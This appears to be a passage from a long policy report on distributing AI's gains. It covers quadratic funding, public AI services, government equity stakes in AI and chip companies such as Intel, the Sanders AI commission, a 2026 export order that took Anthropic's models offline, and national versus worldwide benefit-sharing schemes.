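The formula comes from Samuelson's rule for public goods, under which spending should stop when the last dollar spent is worth one dollar to everyone combined. If a donor who has given *c* adds a little more, the project's total rises by √*F*/√*c* for each extra dollar. The donor stops giving when that increase is worth one dollar to them, so they value a further dollar of funding at √*c*/√*F*. Adding this up over all donors gives √*F*/√*F*, or 1, so the funding satisfies Samuelson's rule.

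The open bookkeeping model that nobody would build cost $100,000 and had three potential users. Gifts of $25,000, $11,111 and $2,778 would fund it, because their square roots add up to about 316, and 316 squared is about 100,000. Each user would pay far less than the model is worth to them, and the matching fund would pay the other $61,111.

Someone has to provide that money, and the formula can require very large amounts. If ten thousand people gave $1 each, a project would be entitled to $100 million. Real programmes therefore set a fixed pot and scale every match down to fit, so the result no longer exactly satisfies Samuelson's rule. Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, started in 2019 with a pot of $25,000 and has since distributed tens of millions of dollars, much of it to projects connected with Ethereum.

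Cheating is the main problem. Someone with $100 can open 100 fake accounts, give $1 from each to their own project and collect $9,900 in matching funds. Identity checks help, but 100 real friends can agree to give $1 each and collect the same amount. Gitcoin has had to screen out suspicious accounts and change its formula. Another defence relies on how the match is calculated, which is by adding an amount for each pair of donors. For example, 100 people who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2. A programme can cap what any one pair adds across all projects, so that people who always give together receive less. The cap also penalises honest neighbours who like the same things.

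Quadratic funding would suit a government that wanted to support a few hundred AI datasets and tools with a modest budget. It would be a poor way to decide on a $400 million training run, because small donors can't judge whether the plan would work, and one organised campaign could take most of the money.

### What a public service would have to show

Lumo could provide the first good evidence on whether people keep using Apertus, because it lets them choose between Apertus and other models. Proton could publish what share of conversations use Apertus and how many people who try it still choose it six months later.

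The quality of a public AI service needs to be tested blind on everyday tasks. Researchers could collect answers to 1,000 real questions about taxes, benefits and tenancy from the public service, a free commercial chatbot and the best open-weight model. Experts who don't know which system gave each answer could then estimate how much each mistake would harm someone who relied on it. Average benchmark scores are less useful because one confident error about a deadline can outweigh dozens of good answers.

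The cost per user depends mostly on how many people use the service regularly. On the assumptions above, developing Apertus costs roughly $30 million a year. With 100,000 regular users, that is $300 each per year, more than the $240 a typical chatbot subscription costs. With one million users, it is $30 each, plus $9 for running the service, and with ten million the total is about $12. If a public service kept a million regular users and did as well as the free alternatives in the blind test, $39 a year each would be easy to defend. If people left it for a commercial chatbot, the government would do better to host the best freely available model and spend the training money on languages and safety research that companies neglect.

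## Can a government both own and regulate AI companies?

A government that runs its own AI service competes with companies it also regulates. If it owns shares in those companies instead, it profits from them while writing their rules. People who want to share AI's gains disagree about the consequences.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office expects the commission in his bill to use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". A director sees a company's plans and can vote against them, while a regulator often learns about a product only after the company has decided to sell it. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) also defends public stakes mainly as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change work and public debate.

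Critics expect a government's financial stake in AI companies to influence the government more than its shareholder votes influence the companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who want to share the wealth by other means, warn on Schneier on Security that a government shareholder would have reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. The American Action Forum expects suppliers to win contracts through their relationship with the White House rather than the quality of their products.

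Other critics fear a government that controls powerful AI more than they fear the companies. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government with half the company's votes could have tried to replace the directors who refused. Reason (2026) objects that Sanders's commission would add a new regulatory regime to the seizure of property.

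### How much a stake changes the government's interest

The government already collects $21 of every $100 of taxable profit from companies that pay the full corporate rate. A public stake would add to that:

| Public stake | Corporate tax | Claim on the remaining $79 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $0 | $21 |
| 5% | $21 | $3.95 | $24.95 |
| 10% | $21 | $7.90 | $28.90 |
| 50% | $21 | $39.50 | $60.50 |

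A 5% stake, like the one OpenAI reportedly offered, would hardly change the government's financial interest, while the 50% stake Sanders proposed would nearly triple it. Governments also restrict things they tax. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which opposes the offer, concedes that Britain promoted electric cars despite its revenue from fossil fuels, and that cigarettes are taxed and tightly controlled.

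The cost of a rule shows up much faster in share prices than in tax receipts. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI companies $10 billion a year in after-tax profit, and investors value that profit at 20 times its yearly amount. The companies would lose $200 billion of market value almost at once, and a fund that owned half of them would lose $100 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, the payout would fall by $5 billion, or about $15 a person. Many voters would accept that for a safer technology, but a president who had taken credit for the fund's growth might find the $100 billion loss harder to accept.

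### Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total. According to Intel, $5.7 billion of this came from grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits.

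Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the government's Intel shares would be non-voting, Newsday reported. The government got ordinary voting shares instead, but it must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions, and it has no board seat or right to inside information. It can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. This option gives the government some influence beyond its votes, because selling the factories could dilute Intel's other shareholders.

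*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the government's Intel stake at about $61 billion at the company's record close on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. By late November the stake was worth close to $25 billion, a paper gain of $16 billion, or about $47 per American. On 2 July, Trump told CNBC that the government had made "60 or $70 billion", although the gain had never exceeded about $52 billion. He clearly regards the share price as his own achievement.

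Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice about letting the government take a 10% stake. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer told the company that refusing "will have consequences" he couldn't predict, and suggested that a friend in the administration could help Intel with customers. Intel's directors found the terms unattractive but approved them within days. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won improvements, and the Justice Department says the law on chip subsidies allows the deal.

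The government then helped Intel find customers. Trump and Lutnick urged Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to use Intel's factories while Apple was seeking relief from a 100% chip tariff, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). Apple got its exemption, and almost a year later Trump announced that Apple would use Intel-made chips, which sent Intel's shares to record highs. Each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds $433 million to the value of the government's stake. Nvidia and SpaceX reportedly signed deals with Intel under similar pressure.

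This looks much like the favouritism that critics predicted, since work for Intel can mean less work for its rivals TSMC and Samsung. It is less clear that the government's stake in Intel caused it. Trump and Cook announced Apple's investment plans on 6 August 2025, 16 days before the Intel deal, so the pressure on Apple may have begun before the government owned any Intel shares. The government also wants advanced chip factories in the US for military reasons. The Intel case can't show whether state ownership weakens AI safety rules, because few such rules apply to a chip factory.

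Nvidia is a useful comparison because critics complain of lax regulation even though the federal government owns no shares in the company. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cite sources who say that Trump approved curbs three times and Lutnick held them up. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that critics blame Lutnick's friendship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and ties to Chinese companies. The comparison is imperfect because in 2025 the government arranged to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chip sales in China (Fortune, 2025), which gave it a financial interest in those exports.

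### A golden share and two dozen other deals

The government's arrangement with U.S. Steel is almost the reverse of the one with Intel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government demanded a golden share. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cutting its promised investment, sending production abroad or closing certain plants early.

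In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, where it employed about 800 people. Lutnick reportedly told the company that Trump would use the golden share to veto the plan, and U.S. Steel reversed its decision. Supporters of public control can fairly count this as a success for the workers, at least in the short run, and the government didn't need a claim on the company's profits to achieve it.

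Other deals combine a public stake with public support. The Defense Department bought $400 million of preferred shares in the rare-earth miner MP Materials (Fortune (2025)). In the same deal, it guaranteed the company a minimum price for its main product for ten years, at nearly double the market price at the time. Smaller American miners without such a deal have to sell at the market price.

By July 2026 the administration had announced deals with more than two dozen companies, according to Wilkins and Tucker. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, calls these holdings an "expansive, risky portfolio". Better Than Random's *Wind of change* compares the supposedly voluntary stakes to a protection racket, in which political favour determines who takes part and on what terms. The Intel papers make that comparison hard to dismiss. But the government made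 that threat while still seeking the stake, and a company that already had a public shareholder under clear rules might be less exposed to this pressure.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it owned no shares in the company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use them. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut the models down for everyone.

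The government used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but according to Lawfare, this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026), and Anthropic restored them the next day.

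Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The company replied that other models on sale posed the same risk, and that a narrow weakness didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order. Amazon was already one of Anthropic's largest investors, so a large financial stake doesn't always stop an owner from raising concerns. Amazon also sells rival models, which may have made doing so easier.

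The episode weakens the case for voting stakes as a way to stop a dangerous product. A commission would need to call and win a vote, which could take weeks, while the letter worked in an afternoon. However, an export order can only restrict who gets a model, whereas directors could also tell a company to spend more on safety testing or to slow down a product that would put many people out of work.

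Critics of state ownership can ask whether a government that owned half of Anthropic would have sent the letter. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) put the company's value at more than $900 billion, so a 5% fall would have cost a government with a half stake at least $22.5 billion.

People who mainly fear the government draw a different lesson. Alan Rozenshtein argues that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal standard for using it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal, *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Harvard Law Review describes the export order as a secret letter that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide. Shareholder votes would add to this power with even fewer limits, because a company can challenge an export order in court, but a shareholder doesn't have to give reasons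 for a vote. This is a good argument for writing clear rules before the government acquires any votes.

### Cars, power plants and cigarettes

The US government has previously owned a company whose safety it regulated. After the 2008 financial crisis it put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of about 60%, and later lost roughly $10 billion on the shares, according to Fortune. During those years GM was selling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The federal car-safety agency considered a formal investigation in 2010 and decided against it. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths.

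The timing looks bad, but the agency had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of GM. In 2012, while it still held GM shares, the government also set much stricter fuel standards for all carmakers. The GM case is therefore only weak evidence that governments regulate companies they own more leniently.

Research on larger groups of organisations supports the critics more clearly. In 2016, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than similar private ones to break the Clean Air Act, and those that broke it were 20% less likely to be fined. Most of these public facilities belong to towns and cities, which have to raise money from voters and can't easily go bankrupt, so the result may apply less to a federal fund that owns shares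 in a profitable company.

A 2001 review by William Megginson and Jeffry Netter found that private companies were generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Lower profits could mean smaller dividends, but most of the evidence concerns companies that governments ran rather than ones in which they held a passive stake.

Japan's tobacco industry shows that when a government owns part of a company, it matters a great deal which officials regulate it. The law requires Japan's government to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco. The finance ministry holds the shares and also oversees the tobacco industry, including cigarette prices and warnings. When the health ministry proposed strict limits on smoking in restaurants, the governing party weakened them, and the law passed in 2018 exempted about half of all eating places. Smoking among Japanese men still fell by about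 two-fifths between 2000 and 2019.

The Thai state owns its cigarette maker outright, yet Thailand banned tobacco advertising in 1992 and in 2019 became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging. The finance ministry owns the company and the health ministry leads on tobacco control, which suggests that separating ownership from regulation helps. But Thailand had opened its market to foreign brands under American pressure shortly before the 1992 ban, so the ban also protected the state company from new competitors. A state that owns an AI company might similarly welcome strict safety rules that new competitors could not afford to meet.

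### What each safeguard would fix

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Officials steering the company through its board | The government still gains when the price rises, and the public has no veto |
| Independent manager | Ministers choosing how to vote | Pressure on the manager, if a president can dismiss them |
| Published votes | Secret deals at shareholder meetings | Private calls to directors, customers and regulators |
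| Diversified holdings | Protecting one company or industry for the fund's sake | Little power to block a harmful decision |
| Separate regulator | The same officials owning and policing a company | Both may answer to the same president |

The government's shares in Intel are close to non-voting, but that didn't prevent the reported pressure on Intel's possible customers. Publishing the government's votes wouldn't have helped either, because the pressure didn't happen at a shareholder meeting. A useful addition would be a public log of every contact officials have with a company in which the government holds shares, or with that company's customers.

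Diversifying a government's holdings does the most to change its financial incentive. Suppose an antitrust case forces AI companies to cut prices, which moves $100 billion of value from their shareholders to other listed companies that buy AI. A fund that owned half of the AI companies would lose $50 billion. A fund that owned 1.5% of every listed company would lose $1.5 billion on AI and gain as much on the others, so its managers would have no financial reason to oppose the case. Norway's suspension of its ethics rules for large technology companies shows that diversification does not completely remove the conflict of interest.

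A government that wants both money and control could give them to separate bodies, as Norway does. One body could run a broad fund that pays the dividend, while the other holds only a golden share, which lets it veto decisions on a short, published list. Neither would then have much reason to protect an AI company's share price. This wouldn't reassure people who fear government control, although a short list of vetoes is less dangerous than half the seats on every board.

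### The Sanders commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Sanders's bill relies heavily on the independence of its seven commissioners. According to the U.S. Senate text, they would have to sell any shares in covered AI companies and wait five years after leaving before working for one. The president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court made that last protection very doubtful. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, it struck down nearly identical limits on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to set such limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer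 protect members of commissions that wield executive power.

Courts would probably see the commission's voting of its shares as executive power. The Court has said that an agency exercises such power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The commission would sit inside the Treasury and use shares taken by law to pursue five goals set by law, even against a company's interests. Supporters of the bill could argue that voting shares is not executive power, because the commission would issue no regulations, judge no cases and sue nobody. That argument is reasonable, since the Court declined to define executive power fully.

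On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission lacks. A 2025 bill would place a commission studying a possible sovereign wealth fund within the Federal Reserve System to keep the commission independent, according to Rep. McGarvey's office (2025). That could work for a study, but placing a fund that votes half of the AI industry's shares there would invite a court to question its connection to central banking and would draw the Federal Reserve into political fights over AI.

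If the commissioners' protection from removal fails, a president could dismiss any whose votes they disliked. Replacements would still have to come from congressional lists and win the Senate's consent, but this is a weak check when one party controls both Congress and the White House. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still use quorums and supermajority votes. Sanders's bill does not require five votes for a decision or five members to be present. Because no more than four commissioners could belong to one party, a five-vote rule would make decisions depend on the support of at least one person from outside that party. If five members also had to be present, a president who dismissed three would leave the commission unable to act instead of gaining control of it.

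The ban on coordinating competitors would cause problems even if someone could enforce it. It covers any vote that "has the effect of coordinating" how rival companies compete, so it could block one of the most valuable uses of the shares. Suppose three companies are each about to release a model that could help people make biological weapons. Voting for a three-month delay at all three would coordinate their conduct, but a delay at only one would put that company at a disadvantage and leave the danger in place. A regulator could require all three to wait. The bill should at least exempt safety measures that the commission has published and a separate regulator has approved.

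### Evidence that could settle it

The two dozen existing deals are enough for a first test of whether investors expect the government to favour companies it partly owns. If they do, rivals' share prices should have fallen on the day the government announced each stake, which researchers could check. Rivals' prices are more informative than the partly owned company's, which may rise just because the company has received public money.

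A better test would compare how officials treat similar companies before and after the government buys into one of them. For export licences, the measures would be approval rates and waiting times for Intel and its American competitors from 2023 onwards. The Commerce Department keeps individual licence decisions confidential, so Congress would have to require their release. If Intel's treatment improved relative to its competitors' only after August 2025, the critics would have much stronger evidence than the Apple story provides.

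Supporters need more cases like Granite City, preferably ones in which a vote stopped something a regulator could not have stopped. For AI, the most useful case would be a repeat of June's order. If the government held 5% of one developer and none of another, and similar weaknesses were found in both companies' models, we could compare how quickly it acted against each. Equal treatment would be evidence in favour of small stakes, but it would be of little use in judging a 50% stake, where the government would have about ten times as much to lose.

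The next change of president could help separate the effects of ownership from those of political friendship. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor* that progressives are considering, ahead of the 2028 election, how to use the government's stakes for their own goals. If companies with a public shareholder keep getting special help under a president of the other party, the shares are probably the cause. If the help instead goes to the new president's friends, whether or not the government owns part of their companies, selling the shares would not end the favouritism.

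## Whose public: one country or the world?

Most current plans would pay the residents of a single country, usually the United States. Senator Sanders's dividend would go to Americans, and so would any income from the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered. Yet Sanders justifies his plan by saying that AI draws on everyone's knowledge, some of which came from Brazilians, Nigerians and Koreans. *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the campaign group Equal Right, argues that the logic of his proposal applies worldwide.

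OpenAI's 5% was worth $42.6 billion in July. Split among 342 million Americans, that is about $125 each. Split among everyone on Earth, it is

$42.6 billion ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ $5 each, once.

If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get 26 cents a year. A worldwide plan therefore needs either far more money than OpenAI offered or a way to choose whom to pay first.

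### What everyone might be owed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the "common good principle" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under this principle, AI far more capable than people should be developed only for "the benefit of all of humanity", guided by ethical ideals that most people accept. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought it would help to agree early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. One reader of the guide replied that everyone would support the principle until they got ahead. That doubt looks stronger now that the leading companies are American. OpenAI's 2018 charter put "broadly distributed benefits" first, but its 5% would go to a fund for one country.

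In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that people everywhere have a claim to the benefits of advanced AI because they are exposed to its risks. If advanced AI could cause human extinction, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it shares the danger, so fairness requires that she also share the gains, whether or not she contributed to the technology.

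Taken literally, though, the argument would require a larger payment than anyone could make, which makes it a better argument for reducing the risk than for setting up a dividend. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is worth $13,000 per person, or about $107 trillion for everyone in the world, which is close to a year of world output.

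*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) defends everyone's claim to benefit materially from advanced technology on five grounds: human rights, the good that sharing could do with relatively little sacrifice, the luck of where people are born, shared knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind. On shared knowledge, they argue that AI developers collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. They conclude that the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection, that people don't owe payment for benefits that simply fall on them, doesn't apply to these developers.

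Showing that everyone contributed is harder. A fisher on a remote island may have written nothing that a model learned from. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the practical course is to ensure that everyone benefits. That answer works better for a schoolteacher in Peru, whose writing may be in the training data, than for the fisher. The argument from luck of birth covers both people, but it applies to banking fortunes as much as to AI.

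Herbert Simon's version of the inheritance argument also gives some support to the national side. He inferred the value of inherited knowledge from the gap between rich and poor countries, so he was measuring something that rich societies had and poor ones lacked. But much of the text AI companies use comes from the internet, to which people all over the world have contributed.

Many people seem to accept the shared-knowledge argument. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs and 13% chose payment for personal data. The respondents were online survey takers, and two-thirds were under 35. The Windfall Trust, which is developing the idea of a global dividend, collaborated on the survey.

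### Why citizens might come first

Supporters of national priority point out that only states can collect taxes, and that no world authority can audit a company or seize its assets. Voters also prefer to fund services in their own country. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that in 2023.

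Countries also bear local burdens from AI. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the Labour MP Byrne (2026) writes that 315 data-centre projects in Britain have applied for grid connections. In the United States, opposition to new data centres has spread across both parties. If AI puts people out of work, their own government will have to support them.

The points about taxes and voters explain who can collect the money, but not who deserves it. Local burdens do create a claim, though mostly for the places with the data centres. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that on one common view states have the first duty to their own residents, and that some people may deserve more than others. They reject only the idea that owners may keep all the benefit. So the two sides disagree mainly about how large each share should be.

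Sending a small share abroad could help many very poor people. If Sanders's fund paid out $350 billion a year and a tenth of it went abroad, each American would get $918 instead of $1,020. The roughly 820 million people who live on less than $3 a day could each receive $43 a year, which would raise their income by at least 4%.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Giving 0.1% rather than nothing would then matter enormously, but giving 10% rather than 1% might matter little. The United States is far from that rich. Today 0.1% of its output is about $32 billion, or $4 per person worldwide. For 0.1% to give everyone $1,000 a year, the US economy would have to be about 256 times as large, which would take 40 years even at 15% annual growth.

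### A bookkeeper in Manila

Countries without leading AI companies could lose jobs at home while other governments tax the profits. The Philippines, for example, has close to two million people who do outsourced work for foreign companies. Suppose the $100-a-month bookkeeper lives in Manila and an American company's AI service replaces her. The table gives the monthly effect on the Philippines before she finds other work:

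| Where the shop is | AI service costs $30 | AI service costs $99 |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | −$30 | −$99 |
| United States | −$100 | −$100 |

If the shop is in Manila, competition among AI companies limits the Philippines' loss, because the $70 the shop saves stays in the country. If the shop is in Ohio, the saving stays in Ohio, and the Philippines loses the whole $100 however cheap AI becomes. Countries that sell office work abroad are therefore the most exposed, and falling prices help them least.

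Yelizarova warns in *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, that factory jobs could follow if robots undercut even the lowest wages and lead companies to bring production home. She cites a PwC forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with $1.7 trillion of it going to developing countries other than China. Those countries would receive about 11% of the gain, though they have well over half the world's people.

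Advanced chips, computing and AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). In spring 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch tracked, and that China had 15%. AI use is spreading more evenly. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones. About two billion people still have no internet access.

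### Six ways to get a share

| Route | What a country could gain | Main limit | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | A claim on profits made abroad | Poor countries have little to invest | Payouts rise in years when jobs or export earnings fall |
| National AI fund | Shares in return for power, land or data | Companies can build elsewhere | The shares earn more than selling the same assets for cash would have |
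| Tax on digital services | Revenue from foreign companies' local sales | Customers may end up paying, and Washington may retaliate | Local prices rise by much less than the tax collects |
| Shared models and computing | AI it could not build alone | The supplier can withdraw it | People keep using it after the subsidy ends |
| Joint public laboratory | A model that its members control | Cost, and access to chips | Members' own hospitals and ministries choose its model over free ones |
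| Worldwide fund | Cash for people anywhere | Nobody has to pay in | Binding contributions arrive for several years and reach people |

**Shares** are the easiest route for a country with savings. Norway already owns large stakes in AI companies, and any government can now buy Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq. But a country with an average income of $1,145 a year, the top of the World Bank's low-income group, would build up a stake slowly. If it saved 1% of income for ten years and earned 7% a year, it would have about $158 per person, enough to pay each person roughly $6 a year. Dennis and colleagues describe a version in which a group of governments buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. That would help poor countries only if rich ones put in most of the money.

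Byrne proposes expanding the UK Sovereign AI Fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. Britain would receive shares in return for things AI companies need, and so take part of the gain when public capital, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private value. He wants Britain to adopt AI faster, and thinks people will resist unless they benefit. He cites a May poll by King's College London in which 65% expected the gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected society to share them fairly.

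This is easier to defend than Sanders's levy because the company gets something for its shares. How much Britain can charge depends on how soon the company could connect elsewhere. Byrne says firms such as Microsoft are being offered grid connections as late as 2033. If a data centre would earn £100 million a year, connecting it in 2028 instead would be worth up to £500 million to its owner. If France could connect it in 2029, Britain's offer would be worth only £100 million. Britain can therefore bargain for a share of what its location adds, but not for much of the profit that Anthropic or OpenAI makes worldwide. A poorer country with little spare electricity could bargain for even less.

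**Digital services taxes** fall on a foreign company's sales to local customers. Britain has charged 2% on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces since 2020. A 3% tax on AI services would collect about $3 from the monopolist's $99 and 90 cents from a $30 service. The Philippines would collect nothing from a sale to a customer in Ohio. Canada dropped its own 3% tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Other small countries would face the same pressure unless many of them acted together. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute reports that Francesco Fuso Nerini, a researcher at the university, also sees national borders as a limit on windfall taxes. He suggests that AI companies contribute voluntarily through existing global funds for development and climate.

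**Shared access** gives people AI without making their country pay to develop it. Early in 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest lower prices in poorer countries, though customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get them. Price is becoming less of an obstacle. They calculated that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost $18 a month, or 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. If the cost of the same quality has since fallen 13-fold a year, the same use now costs less than 20 cents a month. Electricity, internet connections and software in local languages matter more than price. Klinova, who works on AI for development at the United Nations, wants a large programme to build AI for poorer countries' needs, alongside sharing money and access.

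Countries can also pool computing power, which *Predistribution over Redistribution* recommends so that more people can take part in developing AI. Chatham House gives the example of Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners.

**A joint laboratory** would go further. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes one under an international treaty, with a worldwide moratorium and a mechanism for sharing the benefits among member states. Matching Anthropic's computing bill would take about $40 billion a year, which is less of a problem than it sounds. The world outside the United States and China produces roughly $68 trillion a year, so if those countries paid in proportion to income, as CERN's members roughly do, each would owe about 0.06% of its output. They would still have to buy most of the chips from American companies,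 with the US government's permission, and agree on who runs the laboratory. A software developer commenting on *Superintelligence 28* expected an international project to run late and over budget.

**A worldwide fund** is the only route designed to reach the island fisher directly. The Future of Life Institute describes a Windfall Trust in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share, and which a windfall clause could help fund. Yelizarova would begin with the poorest communities and expand as more money arrived. Besides donated shares and taxes, she suggests that AI developers require large customers who automate many jobs to pay into the fund as a condition of access. She admits that this would depend on developers coordinating and customers being willing to comply.

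She also draws a lesson from Russia, which gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. A global fund could avoid this by making its shares impossible to sell. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 67% of respondents wanted a global fund to send cash straight to people, and almost half named corruption as a concern.

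### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to keep talking about AI but have made no binding commitment to share its income. The UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists "bridging AI divides" among the Dialogue's themes. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

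António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion to build basic capacity in developing countries. That is 37 cents per person worldwide, and it would pay for skills and computing, not dividends. The fund was still a proposal in July 2026. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), from South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, urged governments to put it into effect.

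The separate series of AI summits has produced statements of intent. About 60 countries signed one on inclusive AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that refers to a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who gets AI's benefits. This rivalry could help poorer countries if each side offers better terms to win them over, but the sums have been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

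### Sharing without spreading dangerous capabilities

Sharing advanced models or chips could also spread the ability to do harm. Dennis and colleagues fear that more governments and groups could use AI for surveillance or biological weapons, and that more competitors at the frontier would push developers to cut safety testing. Poorer countries might suffer most from an attack because they have fewer resources to respond.

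This is a serious objection to publishing the most capable models or shipping large numbers of chips without checks, but it hardly applies to dividends, taxes or cash. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when knowledge is dangerous, its owners can share finished tools and services instead. A clinic in Malawi can use an AI service to read X-rays without holding a model that could help someone design a virus. Dennis and colleagues use the term "structured access" for arrangements in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and limits what users can do with it.

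But a developer that can restrict a service can also switch it off. Dennis and colleagues warned that powerful states might threaten to cut off countries that depend on their AI. A hospital abroad that relied on Anthropic's best models would have had no say when the US government forced those models offline in June 2026. Keeping an older open-weight model ready as a backup would reduce that danger at little cost, since anyone can already download it.

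Some researchers would offer countries access to advanced AI in return for accepting safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" whose members would get safe technology in exchange for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats benefit sharing as a way to persuade countries that don't develop frontier AI to sign a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, though Dennis and colleagues note that the lasting inequality between its nuclear and non-nuclear members is increasingly disputed.

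Conditions on sharing make sense for frontier chips and models, because the danger comes from the chips and models themselves. They are much harder to justify for X-ray readings or a cash payment to someone living on $3 a day. A deal that offers computing power in return for inspections would be working if countries let inspectors into data centres they would otherwise have kept closed, and if the computing power arrived on time.
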